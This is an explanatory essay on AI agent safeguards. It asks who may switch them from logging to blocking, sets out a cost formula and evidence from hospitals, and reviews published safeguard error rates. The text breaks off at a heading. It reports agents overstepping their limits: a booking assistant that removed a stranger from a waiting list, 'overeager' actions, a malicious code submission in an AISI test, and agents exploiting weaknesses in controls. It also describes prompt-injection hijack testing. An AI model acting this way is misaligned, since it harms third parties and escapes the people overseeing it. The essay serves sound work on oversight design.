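# Who should decide when an AI safeguard may block actions, and how that authority can avoid a single point of trust

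## What changes when an AI safeguard goes from advising to blocking?

An AI safeguard is a mechanism outside an AI model that checks the model's proposed actions against written rules. Safeguards matter most for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking steps themselves, such as sending emails, editing customer records, placing orders and paying invoices. When an agent proposes an action the rules forbid, a safeguard in advisory mode records the breach and lets the action proceed, while a safeguard in blocking mode stops it. Switching authority is the power to move a safeguard from one mode to the other. It may belong to a company, a government or a group of people who must agree before anything changes, and some designs replace the holder with a set of published conditions. Each arrangement has to account for the chance that the holder disappears, makes a mistake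 or comes under someone else's control.

The developer, the company that trains and supplies a model, usually builds some protections into it. Operators, the organisations that run AI systems and are responsible for what those systems do, have reason to want more. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that built-in protections may fall short in higher-risk settings. The NCSC advises adding controls wherever the organisation could not tolerate the consequences of a failure.

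### One order, from proposal to refusal

Suppose forty companies run purchasing agents on an online marketplace that passes every order through a shared safeguard. All forty are relying parties, meaning they depend on the safeguard's verdicts about their own agents and everyone else's. One of them, a manufacturer, allows its agent to spend up to $250,000 per order, and the agent proposes an order for $310,000.

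That is a large sum for this kind of trade. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots have made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, an average of about 30 cents each. A large order just makes the consequences easier to see.

The order first reaches a gateway, a program between the agents and the suppliers. The gateway sends the order to an evaluator, which compares it with the agent's authorisation. Kroehl gives a sample authorisation for a purchasing agent with the same cap of 250,000, in a digital token tied to the dollar. The agent may place orders but may not access the shop's administrative pages. It may make at most twenty transactions an hour, only between 08:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and only with counterparties that have a trust score of at least 60. It may not pass its authority on to another agent, and the authorisation expires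 after three months.

Kroehl's evaluator denies anything the authorisation does not permit, and a prohibition overrides a permission. It therefore denies an order that exceeds the cap by $60,000, even if the order meets every other condition. The evaluator signs this verdict cryptographically and returns it. The enforcement point, here the gateway, then either passes the order to the supplier or refuses it.

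Kroehl distinguishes issuing a verdict from enforcing it. A denial blocks an action only when some party refuses that action. MolTrust, the system he describes, issues a signed verdict but does not enforce it, so an operator that wants refusals has to add a small piece of connecting software to its own gateway. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which had only dozens of agents in its registry when he wrote and had not yet commissioned an independent security audit. Although his paper is good evidence of how the parts fit together, it offers only weak evidence of how they would withstand an attack.

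The whole path also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the supplier. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation. MolTrust adds a monitor in the operating system, below the agent's own process, to catch what the gateway misses. Kroehl concedes that a compromised host machine can evade the monitor.

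### The modes, and who pays in each

Commercial products already offer both advisory and blocking modes. Tetrate's *Managing Guardrails*, the manual for a product that checks AI interactions, describes a Monitoring mode that logs violations and an Enforce mode that blocks them. An administrator switches modes by using a dropdown menu and clicking Save. GOVERN's *Enforcement Modes*, the manual for a similar product, describes three modes. "Log" records the violation, "flag" also alerts staff, and "block" stops the request and returns an error.

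An intermediate option between alerting and blocking is to hold the action until a person approves it. The NCSC guidance covers this as "human-in-the-loop". Turner mentions one form, a proxy that requires manual approval before an agent communicates outside agreed boundaries.

| Mode | The $310,000 order | Who is likely to lose first | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Goes through, and leaves an entry in a record | The manufacturer, which has overspent | The manufacturer, once somebody reads the record |
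| Warn | Goes through, and staff get an alert | The manufacturer, unless staff reach the supplier in time | The manufacturer, sooner |
| Hold for approval | Waits for a named person | Either side, if the price or delivery date slips | Both sides, about the delay |
| Block | Never reaches the supplier | The supplier loses a sale and the manufacturer lacks the goods | Both sides, against whoever turned blocking on |

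Who pays depends on the contracts and on how a court treats an agent that exceeds its authority. If the court holds the manufacturer to the order, the manufacturer pays $310,000 for goods it may not want; otherwise, the supplier bears the cost of filling the order. In advisory mode, the marketplace looks bad either way, because its own log shows that it had already received a denial when it passed the order on.

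Suppose the manufacturer's finance director raised the limit to $350,000 that morning, but the new authorisation had not reached the evaluator. The mistaken denial does no harm if the evaluator only advises. If it can block, the sale is lost, and both companies will want to know who gave the marketplace the right to stop them.

An agent can harm people who have no dealings with the safeguard. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo the change. A log entry would not have helped that customer. Similarly, a company on the marketplace could lose the last of a supplier's stock to an order that the safeguard had already found out of bounds.

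Operators mostly start with safeguards that only advise, or at least their suppliers tell them to. Tetrate recommends running a new guardrail in Monitoring mode first so that staff can adjust it for false alarms, though it is harder to say how rare false alarms must become before anyone turns on blocking. The NCSC takes a similar view of automation in cyber defence, where a mistaken action can break a working business. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency's framework for finding the lowest-risk actions to automate often identifies tasks that advise a human without changing systems. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said the main obstacle to automated defence was organisational politics more than technology. He was not discussing safeguards on purchasing agents, but a safeguard that blocks actions is also an automated defence,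 and someone in the organisation has to accept the blame when it blocks the wrong one.

Safeguards can also break down. When one does, a fail-open system lets actions proceed, while in a fail-closed system the enforcement point refuses them. If the evaluator stops answering at 14:00, a fail-open marketplace lets the $310,000 order through without a verdict. A fail-closed marketplace halts purchases by all forty companies, even though nearly all of their orders were within their limits. Kroehl's design for an operator's own gateway is fail-closed.

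If a marketplace's blocking safeguard fails open, letting actions through when the evaluator is down, an attacker can bypass every rule by disabling the evaluator. If it fails closed, the same attack stops trade. Advisory mode doesn't involve this choice, because an advisory safeguard never blocks actions, even when it is working.

### Four powers

Deciding the fate of the $310,000 order takes four powers, which people often run together.

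The manufacturer set the $250,000 cap, and the marketplace may add its own rules. How these rules are drafted matters more than it may seem. Under Kroehl's sample terms, the agent could get its $310,000 order approved by splitting it into two orders of $155,000. The terms would also permit twenty orders an hour at the full cap, for a total of $5 million an hour.

Someone issues the verdict, someone sets the mode (advising or blocking), and someone may be able to override a verdict. Applying a numerical cap takes no judgement, but a rule against "unusual" orders would give the evaluator a good deal of discretion. An override lets one denied action through while the safeguard keeps blocking others. A purchasing manager who knows why the parts cost $310,000 this month would use an override.

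Whoever sets the mode can nullify the other three powers without editing a rule or tampering with a verdict. Suppose the marketplace moves its safeguard to advisory mode at 14:00. The cap is still $250,000 and the evaluator still issues correct, signed denials, but the denied orders go through. The manager has nothing to override because no orders are blocked.

Switching a shared safeguard from blocking to advisory mode takes one setting and affects forty companies at once. If an impatient administrator switches it for ten minutes to get one order through, the other thirty-nine agents can also act without being blocked for those ten minutes. A rule-writer can also defeat the safeguard by raising the cap to a billion dollars, and a manager can do so by overriding every refusal, but the rule-writer has to change a text that others can read, and the manager has to work order by order.

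The mode-setter's power is limited, because the mode-setter cannot refuse an order that the rules allow and the evaluator approves. Turning on blocking enforces every rule already in the file, including rules written when a breach was only logged.

Settings that are not labeled as modes can also give someone authority over whether a safeguard blocks. In Tetrate's product, a disabled guardrail processes no requests, so the Disable button overrides whatever mode is selected in the dropdown menu. GOVERN lets a customer promote a rule from log to flag, and then to block, after set numbers of violations. Whoever chooses those numbers decides when the rule will start blocking, perhaps months before it does. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed determines whether actions are allowed or blocked while the safeguard is down.

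Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The list does not include who may decide that the safeguard will start or stop blocking actions.

The omission does little harm when a company gates only its own agent. The manufacturer can run a safeguard in its own gateway and hold all four powers itself. Kroehl treats this as the simple case because the operator acts under its own authority, has its own override, and carries the duty of human oversight. On the shared marketplace, the powers are split among different parties. The manufacturer writes the cap, an outside service may issue the verdict, and the marketplace sets the mode for companies that never chose its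 administrator. Kroehl observes that the verdict is the same in both settings and only the party acting on it differs.

### Blocking an action and shutting down an agent

A block refuses one action and leaves the agent running. The manufacturer's agent could submit a $240,000 order a minute later and get it approved. A shutdown, or "kill switch", stops an agent, or every agent running on a given model, including agents that have broken no rule. A block takes effect before the order leaves the gateway, while people usually use a shutdown after something has happened.

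The NCSC's interim guidance, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, covers shutdown. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the post to 20 August 2026, and Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, notes that formal guidance will supersede it. Turner quotes its central demand, that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent at once. The guidance adds that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that the operator may also have to restrict network access and cut the connection between the agent and the computers that run the model.

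Those measures prevent new instructions but do not recall any that have already gone out. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. On the marketplace, the manufacturer might halt its agent three minutes after the $310,000 order went through and still owe the money. Something similar happened in a real test in July at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, where the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a public software project before staff stopped the evaluations.

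A shutdown can also be too broad and still miss some copies of a model. Gulf News points out that a provider controls its own service but not copies that others run independently. If thirty of the forty agents depended on one developer's hosted model, a shutdown by that developer would stop thirty companies from buying anything, while a company running its own copy could continue.

Blocking and shutdown therefore raise the same question of authority, though politicians have so far paid more attention to shutdown. California's governor, for example, asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs. Somebody has to decide when to stop an agent and when to let it restart, and Gulf News argues that a business should settle both before an incident. The same article says that under OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within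 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

In practice the two powers overlap. Kroehl's sample authorisation includes an address where an evaluator can check whether the issuer has revoked it. After a revocation, everything the agent proposes is denied. If the safeguard is in blocking mode, this effectively shuts down the agent's purchasing, but in advisory mode the denials would only be logged and the agent would go on buying.

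### Keys, ledgers and anchoring

Many proposals for holding switching authority rely on cryptography. A signing key is a secret number with a public counterpart. The holder uses the secret number to sign a file, and anyone with the public counterpart can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the file since. If the evaluator signs its denial of the $310,000 order, the marketplace cannot later pass the denial off as an approval. But a signature identifies only the key, not the person using it, so a thief who copies the key can sign as its owner. An owner who loses the key can no longer sign with it.

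A ledger, or chain, is a record, such as a blockchain, that many computers keep jointly under common rules so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. Kroehl points out that a ledger can still halt, omit entries or split into conflicting versions.

Anchoring means publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of a document, often on a ledger. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, so anyone with a copy of the document can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. MolTrust anchors its technical specification on a ledger called Base. Somebody still has to keep a copy of the document, because the fingerprint does not contain it, and anchoring does not show that the document is accurate.

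None of these tools blocks an order. The marketplace could sign and anchor a notice that blocking begins on 1 November, which would make any later change to the wording easy to detect. But the $310,000 order would go through on 2 November if the administrator had left the dropdown on advisory.

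## When is a safeguard reliable enough to block?

Suppliers tell operators to keep a new safeguard in advisory mode until its false alarms are rare. The acceptable false alarm rate depends largely on how common harmful actions are, because when they are rare, even a safeguard that sounds accurate can be wrong in most of its refusals.

### A million actions a day

Suppose agents propose 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. The safeguard catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

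| | Denied | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All actions | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the safeguard's 10,940 denials are correct, or about 9%. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so wrongly denying just 1% of them produces 9,990 false alarms. If 1% of actions were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same safeguard would be right in 49% of its denials. Better detection hardly helps, because even a safeguard that caught every harmful action would be right in only 9% of its denials. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

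In advisory mode, those 10,940 denials go to human reviewers. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 365 hours a day, which would require about 46 people working eight-hour shifts. An operator with three reviewers will leave most of the denials unread.

Blocking may still be justified when only 9% of refusals are correct, or about ten wrong refusals for each right one. This could be true if a wrong refusal delays an agent by a few seconds but a missed harm empties a bank account.

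### The switching condition

Weighing the two kinds of error requires six quantities. Let h be the harmful share of proposed actions, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate. Let H be the average loss from a harm, C the average loss from a wrong refusal, and r the share of detected harms that reviewers would stop in time even in advisory mode.

Harms that the safeguard misses go through in both modes, so they drop out of the comparison. For each proposed action, blocking stops h·d harms on average, while reviewers in advisory mode stop h·d·r. The gain from blocking is therefore h·d·(1−r)·H. The loss comes from harmless actions that the safeguard refuses, and equals (1−h)·f·C. Blocking is better when

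h · d · (1 − r) · H > (1 − h) · f · C

With the numbers above and r = 0.5, the left side is 0.000475 × H and the right side is 0.00999 × C, so H must exceed about 21 times C. If a wrong refusal costs $100, blocking is worthwhile when the average harm costs more than about $2,100. The required ratio grows almost in proportion to how rare harmful actions are. It is about 210 if one action in 10,000 is harmful and about 2 if one in 100 is.

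Whether a safeguard is reliable enough to block also depends on how good the reviewers are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gives a rough value for r. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its programming agent, which runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each risky command. In "auto mode", a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) replaces the user's approval and blocks the actions it labels unsafe.

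Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, swapped one approval prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People had approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and rejected the other 137, so r is about 15%. At that value, the break-even ratio in the worked example falls from 21 to about 12.

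Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and its testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. They also saw no warning that a safeguard had flagged the command. A reviewer who saw one could do better, at least early in a session. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker can learn from a refusal and try a variant. Detection rates measured in advisory mode, when attackers had no refusals to learn from, may therefore overstate how much the safeguard will catch once it can block. Anthropic limits retries by falling back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

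Users also adapt to safeguards, sometimes by bypassing them. OpenAI says that when it trained a model to review programmers' code, it accepted a somewhat lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass defences that are slow or noisy. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In advisory mode, reviewers stop a share r of the detected harms. If blocking drives more than 1 − r of the harmful actions to unguarded tools, it prevents less harm than advisory mode did, even if wrong refusals do no harm.

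Because H is an average, it also hides how much the harm varies between errors. One ruinous payment can outweigh a thousand small overcharges, and H describes neither. Wrong refusals also tend to come in clusters. An out-of-date spending limit can block every large order a company places in a morning, and forty refusals in one morning may stop a production line that would have coped with forty spread over a year.

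### What happened when hospitals blocked orders

Hospitals have been choosing between advising and blocking for years. Their ordering software can warn a doctor about a dangerous prescription and let the doctor click past the warning (a soft stop), or it can refuse the order (a hard stop).

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin, which slows blood clotting, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, the researchers assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to the stop, which refused the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed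 both drugs.

The desired response to an alert was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the nearly hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). At the control group's rate, the nearly hard-stop group would have given up about 26 orders, so the stop accounts for roughly 85 of the 111.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received treatment late, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the stop so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually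 hurt people".

In the formula's terms, the board could weigh four instances of C against about 85 avoided drug combinations. But the trial's main result was about prescribing, and not every avoided combination would have caused a bleed. Without an estimate of how many bleeds the stop prevented, the numbers are not enough to justify either the board's first judgement or its second.

A milder intervention seems to achieve much less. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested a warning about taking warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. A version that required clinicians to respond worked no better than a passive one.

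Later studies mostly favour hard stops, though they provide more evidence about benefits than about harms. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and the hard stop did better in three. None compared how often patients suffered adverse events under each. The review also describes a study in which the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. This would have defeated the rule and damaged the patient's record.

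A more recent comparison comes from a 652-bed hospital in New York State that wanted doctors to stop testing patients on laxatives for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a soft stop made no difference to the hospital's standardised infection rate, even with an epidemiologist contacting each doctor who ignored it. A hard stop then brought the rate down. The two phases ran one after the other, without randomisation. Refusing tests can also lower the reported rate whether or not fewer patients are infected, because American hospitals report each new positive test.

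At the University of North Carolina's medical centre, a hard stop on the same test allowed exceptions. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, followed 85 orders that broke the guidelines. Specialist doctors reviewed 53 of them and approved 33, so by their judgement the rule had been wrong in 62% of the cases they saw. None of the 20 patients whose tests they refused was later treated for the infection, and the one who later warranted a test tested negative. The other 32 orders bypassed the specialists, though the bypass rate fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth as managers followed up with the doctors responsible.

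The rule did little damage in North Carolina because a specialist could correct it and most patients could wait for a test, whereas the patients in Philadelphia needed their drugs at once. A safeguard for AI agents is likely to block some actions that can wait for a correction and others that can't, sometimes under the same rule.

### How often AI safeguards are wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most useful published figures for an agent safeguard. The safeguard is a classifier with two stages: a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one that reasons about what the first one flags. On 10,000 real commands and other tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what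 its user wanted.

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is based on nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

The first stage alone missed fewer of the overeager actions (6.6%) but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With h at 0.1% and r at 0.5, the switching condition requires H to be about 182 times C to justify blocking on the first stage alone, but only about 10 times C with both stages. Blocking is therefore much easier to justify with both stages, even though they miss more harms, because the second stage cuts false alarms about twentyfold.

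Even at a rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal if errors were independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning the denial to the agent with a reason, after which the agent usually finds another way to do the job. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is available to ask, so repeated denials end the whole process and C is much larger.

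Some safeguards decide what to block before a task starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that predict which permissions an agent will need and withhold the rest. It reports that the model RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did so in 11%. In blocking mode, those tasks fail unless a user is there to grant the missing permission.

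A safeguard's error rates depend heavily on the actions it screens. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test on Anthropic's classifier, using tasks that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Of 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. It therefore blocked both kinds at almost the same rate, so a denial on those tasks was almost no evidence that an action was harmful. The tasks were much harder than ordinary work, and BestHub notes that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. An operator whose instructions are often vague should still worry about whether its own rate is closer to 17% or 81%.

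Configuring the same product differently can matter as much. *Parallax* (2026) describes a safeguard that blocked none of 50 legitimate agent actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 in its strictest. Fourteen of the 18 came from a classifier that was trained to detect malicious instructions in text but was applied to actions such as writing a file or sending an email. Its confidence score was 100% for those mistakes, so raising the confidence threshold would not have removed them.

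Wrong refusals can also be concentrated in one group of users. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Anthropic built to stop its models from giving dangerous help, wrongly flagged 1.50% of ordinary chemistry exam questions and 26.05% of expert-level ones. These classifiers check conversations, not actions. According to the paper, larger classifiers should narrow the gap. Until they do, a tool can have a low overall rate of wrong refusals and still be close to useless for professional chemists.

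*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only classifiers on material in the form of images. They blocked 0 of 100 harmful inputs and 0 of 200 harmless ones, because the content never reached them. A tester who looked only at the harmless inputs would have recorded a perfect false-alarm rate and missed the failure.

Detection rates are harder still to measure on live traffic. In the worked example, the 50 missed harms are among 989,060 allowed actions, so someone checking allowed actions at random would find about one miss in every 19,800. Developers therefore construct harmful cases for testing. OpenAI used real internal traffic to measure how much its reviewer for the Codex programming agent interferes with work, but used synthetic sets to measure safety because dangerous actions seldom appear in the real traffic. OpenAI says the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. False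 alarms can therefore make up at most roughly 1% of reviewed actions, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer misses.

A constructed test can also credit the safeguard with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they read. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, and that an average of 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the safeguard, h in the formula should count only the harmful actions that still reach it. For a well-behaved model, that share may be very small, in which case false alarms dominate the calculation.

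### Promoting one rule at a time

An operator can apply the condition to one part of a safeguard at a time. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce*, the manual for a product that checks how an organisation's computers use AI tools, sets out four steps: collect data, adjust the rules, promote a rule, and only then start enforcing. The safeguard can block an interaction only after two settings change, one for the rule and one for the computer. Before an administrator changes the computer's setting, the screen shows how many interactions from the past 24 hours the safeguard would have blocked.

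That number shows how disruptive blocking would be, but somebody still has to examine the cases and decide which denials were right. It can also mislead because, as the manual warns, it is always zero if every rule is set only to log. Small samples can mislead too. Parallax's default configuration raised no false alarms in 50 harmless actions, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. It takes about 300 harmless actions without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

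Rules that take no judgement to apply, such as the marketplace's $250,000 cap, are good candidates for early promotion to blocking. The *Parallax* results support this, since all 18 wrong refusals came from the classifier or from a language model acting as evaluator, and none from the simpler checks. The marketplace could block on the cap and leave a rule against "unusual" orders advisory for months. Promoting rules separately also makes complaints easier to trace.

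The next step is to apply the promoted rule to a small share of traffic. Casalboni (2026), in *Runtime governance for agentic AI*, suggests starting with 1%, checking results over 24-hour periods and pausing when they get worse. He works for Unleash, which sells software for such rollouts, and offers the figures as cautious defaults without a trial to support them. In the worked example, 1% of traffic is 10,000 actions a day, of which only ten are harmful and about 100 are wrongly refused. A serious false-alarm problem would show up within a day, but measuring the detection rate would take months.

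The marketplace would also do better to pick the 1% by company, preferably from volunteers, and apply the rule to everything those companies' agents propose. If it picked individual orders at random, an agent could resubmit a refused order and have a 99% chance of escaping the block.

The operator should also decide in advance what would send a rule back to advisory mode. Under the switching condition, if the parties agree that a harm is 30 times as bad as a wrong refusal and the other values stay as before, blocking stops being worthwhile when the false-alarm rate exceeds about 1.4%. The marketplace might promote a rule to blocking when its rate is below 1% and demote it above 1.4%, so that the mode does not switch back and forth every week. Whether a program should make that change by itself is a separate question. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder for someone who has just lost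 money to choose them.

Error rates measured in advisory mode go out of date as agents and their tasks change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method for detecting such drift in four safety classifiers. The method flagged 91.5% of the cases where the traffic had changed and 5.6% of the matching cases where it had not. That is accurate enough to prompt a fresh check of the error rates, but it would miss about one change in twelve. The operator therefore also needs to review a random sample of refusals on a schedule, because complaints and appeals would miss people who gave up and went elsewhere.

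Before a safeguard starts blocking actions, its operator should test that switching it back to monitoring stops the blocking. In versions of Wazuh's software up to 2.10.0, switching a computer to monitoring did not affect four of the product's components, which kept blocking. An administrator who made the switch during an incident would have believed that the safeguard was only monitoring.

### Who puts a price on the errors

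An operator can estimate h, d, f and r given enough traffic and time, but setting H and C requires a judgment about whose losses count, which can't be derived from traffic.

On the marketplace, suppose an order over the cap costs the manufacturer $100,000 on average, and a wrongly refused order costs it $1,000 in delay. For the manufacturer, the ratio is 100, well above 21, so blocking is worthwhile. But each wrong refusal also costs the supplier $6,000 in lost profit. With the same error rates, counting that loss raises C to $7,000 and cuts the ratio to about 14, below 21, so the safeguard should stay advisory.

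People outside the contract may not be counted in either calculation. In the case the Australian agency relayed, an AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The stranger bore the loss, but neither the assistant's owner nor its developer had consulted them about H. A chemist has a similar complaint about C when a classifier keeps refusing their legitimate questions.

Companies already set these values, usually without writing them down. Anthropic says it tried to reduce its classifier's 17% miss rate by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To conclude that, it had to decide how bad deleting a branch of code is compared with interrupting an engineer, and it did so for every customer who uses the default settings.

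## Should the company that builds or runs the AI hold the authority?

Companies already decide how to weigh missed harms against wrong refusals, so they are a natural choice to decide when a safeguard may block actions. Operators have a claim to that authority because they are responsible for their own agents, and developers have a separate claim because they can block the agents of every customer who uses their hosted models.

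### The operator's case

The manufacturer gave its purchasing agent permission to spend, so it can withdraw that permission without anyone else's agreement, just as it could cap an employee's credit card. Kroehl calls it operator-local enforcement when a company blocks its own agent's actions.

The operator also knows the context. If an order is denied because of an out-of-date spending limit, the manufacturer's staff can recognise the mistake, whereas the marketplace sees only an order above the cap. Because the operator controls its own gateway, it can change the mode within seconds if somebody is paying attention and knows it is their job.

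In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses an escalator accident to show that a power to stop can go unused even when people are close to the switch. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The case also favours giving the power to someone with a duty to use it. The operator of an AI agent is a candidate because operators are usually easy to identify.

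### Providers design the stop, deployers staff it

The EU AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses one under its own authority, as an operator does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that providers must design a system that people can oversee, and deployers must organise the people who oversee it. Kroehl instead says that the oversight duty in Article 14 falls on the company that uses his protocol to gate its agents.

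Both duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what overseers must be able to do under Article 14: understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must build the system so that overseers can do all of this.

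The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must promptly tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use.

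Suspending use shuts the system down rather than blocking an action. Otherwise, the Act lets deployers organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. The deployer therefore chooses who holds switching authority, but it can't satisfy the Act by naming a junior employee whose decisions are ignored.

Kroehl's account fits a company that builds its own agent, because that company is both provider and deployer. A company that buys an agent depends on the stop mechanism its provider designed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also notes that over-trust depends partly on working conditions, which the deployer controls, yet the Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of it.

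Advisory mode may also fail to meet Article 14 for some agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that providers must design for oversight that anticipates an agent's behaviour if reacting to it is not effective enough. On that reading, a provider could not rely on a log that staff read after the money had gone.

None of these duties applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys machine parts probably belongs to neither group, so the manufacturer may never owe these duties. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only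 contracts, if anything, will settle whether a human can really step in. For now, the operator's knowledge of the agent's job is therefore the strongest part of its case, and the legal duty is the weakest.

### A floor that teams can raise but not lower

People within the same operator may disagree about blocking. OutSystems, which sells software for building applications and agents, lets a customer's administrator set mandatory guardrails separately for development, testing and production. Programmers cannot weaken these guardrails or switch them off, but they can make a setting stricter for their own agent, for example by changing the treatment of personal information from "Log" to "Mask" or "Block".

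With this restriction, a sales team with a Friday deadline can't quietly return its agent to advisory mode, and the company doesn't have to negotiate the minimum with each team. But the administrator still decides whether that minimum is "Log" or "Block". If it is "Log", every team can stay in advisory mode without breaking a rule. The one-way restriction applies only to programmers, so the company needs a separate rule for when an administrator may lower the minimum across all its agents.

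The arrangement also assumes that stricter is safer. The hospital trial of the warfarin stop gives reason to doubt this, because patients in it received necessary drugs late. A cautious team could tighten every setting and halt its own production line, without anyone in the company having agreed to accept lost production in exchange for stricter safeguards.

Another approach is to sort actions by risk. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The gateway enforces these tiers before the agent can act. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

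Whoever sorts actions into tiers holds much of the authority to turn blocking on or off. Moving orders above $250,000 from "approve" to "notify" has the same effect on them as turning off blocking, but it would look like routine maintenance. Whoever picks the default decides what happens to an order when no reviewer is available, such as at three in the morning. AWS advises companies to log each decision with the reviewer's name, the reason and the time, and Kroehl plans a standard format in which operators would sign a record of each override. A company would do well to keep the same record for changes to the tiers, which affect far more actions than any override.

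### Developers can block every customer at once

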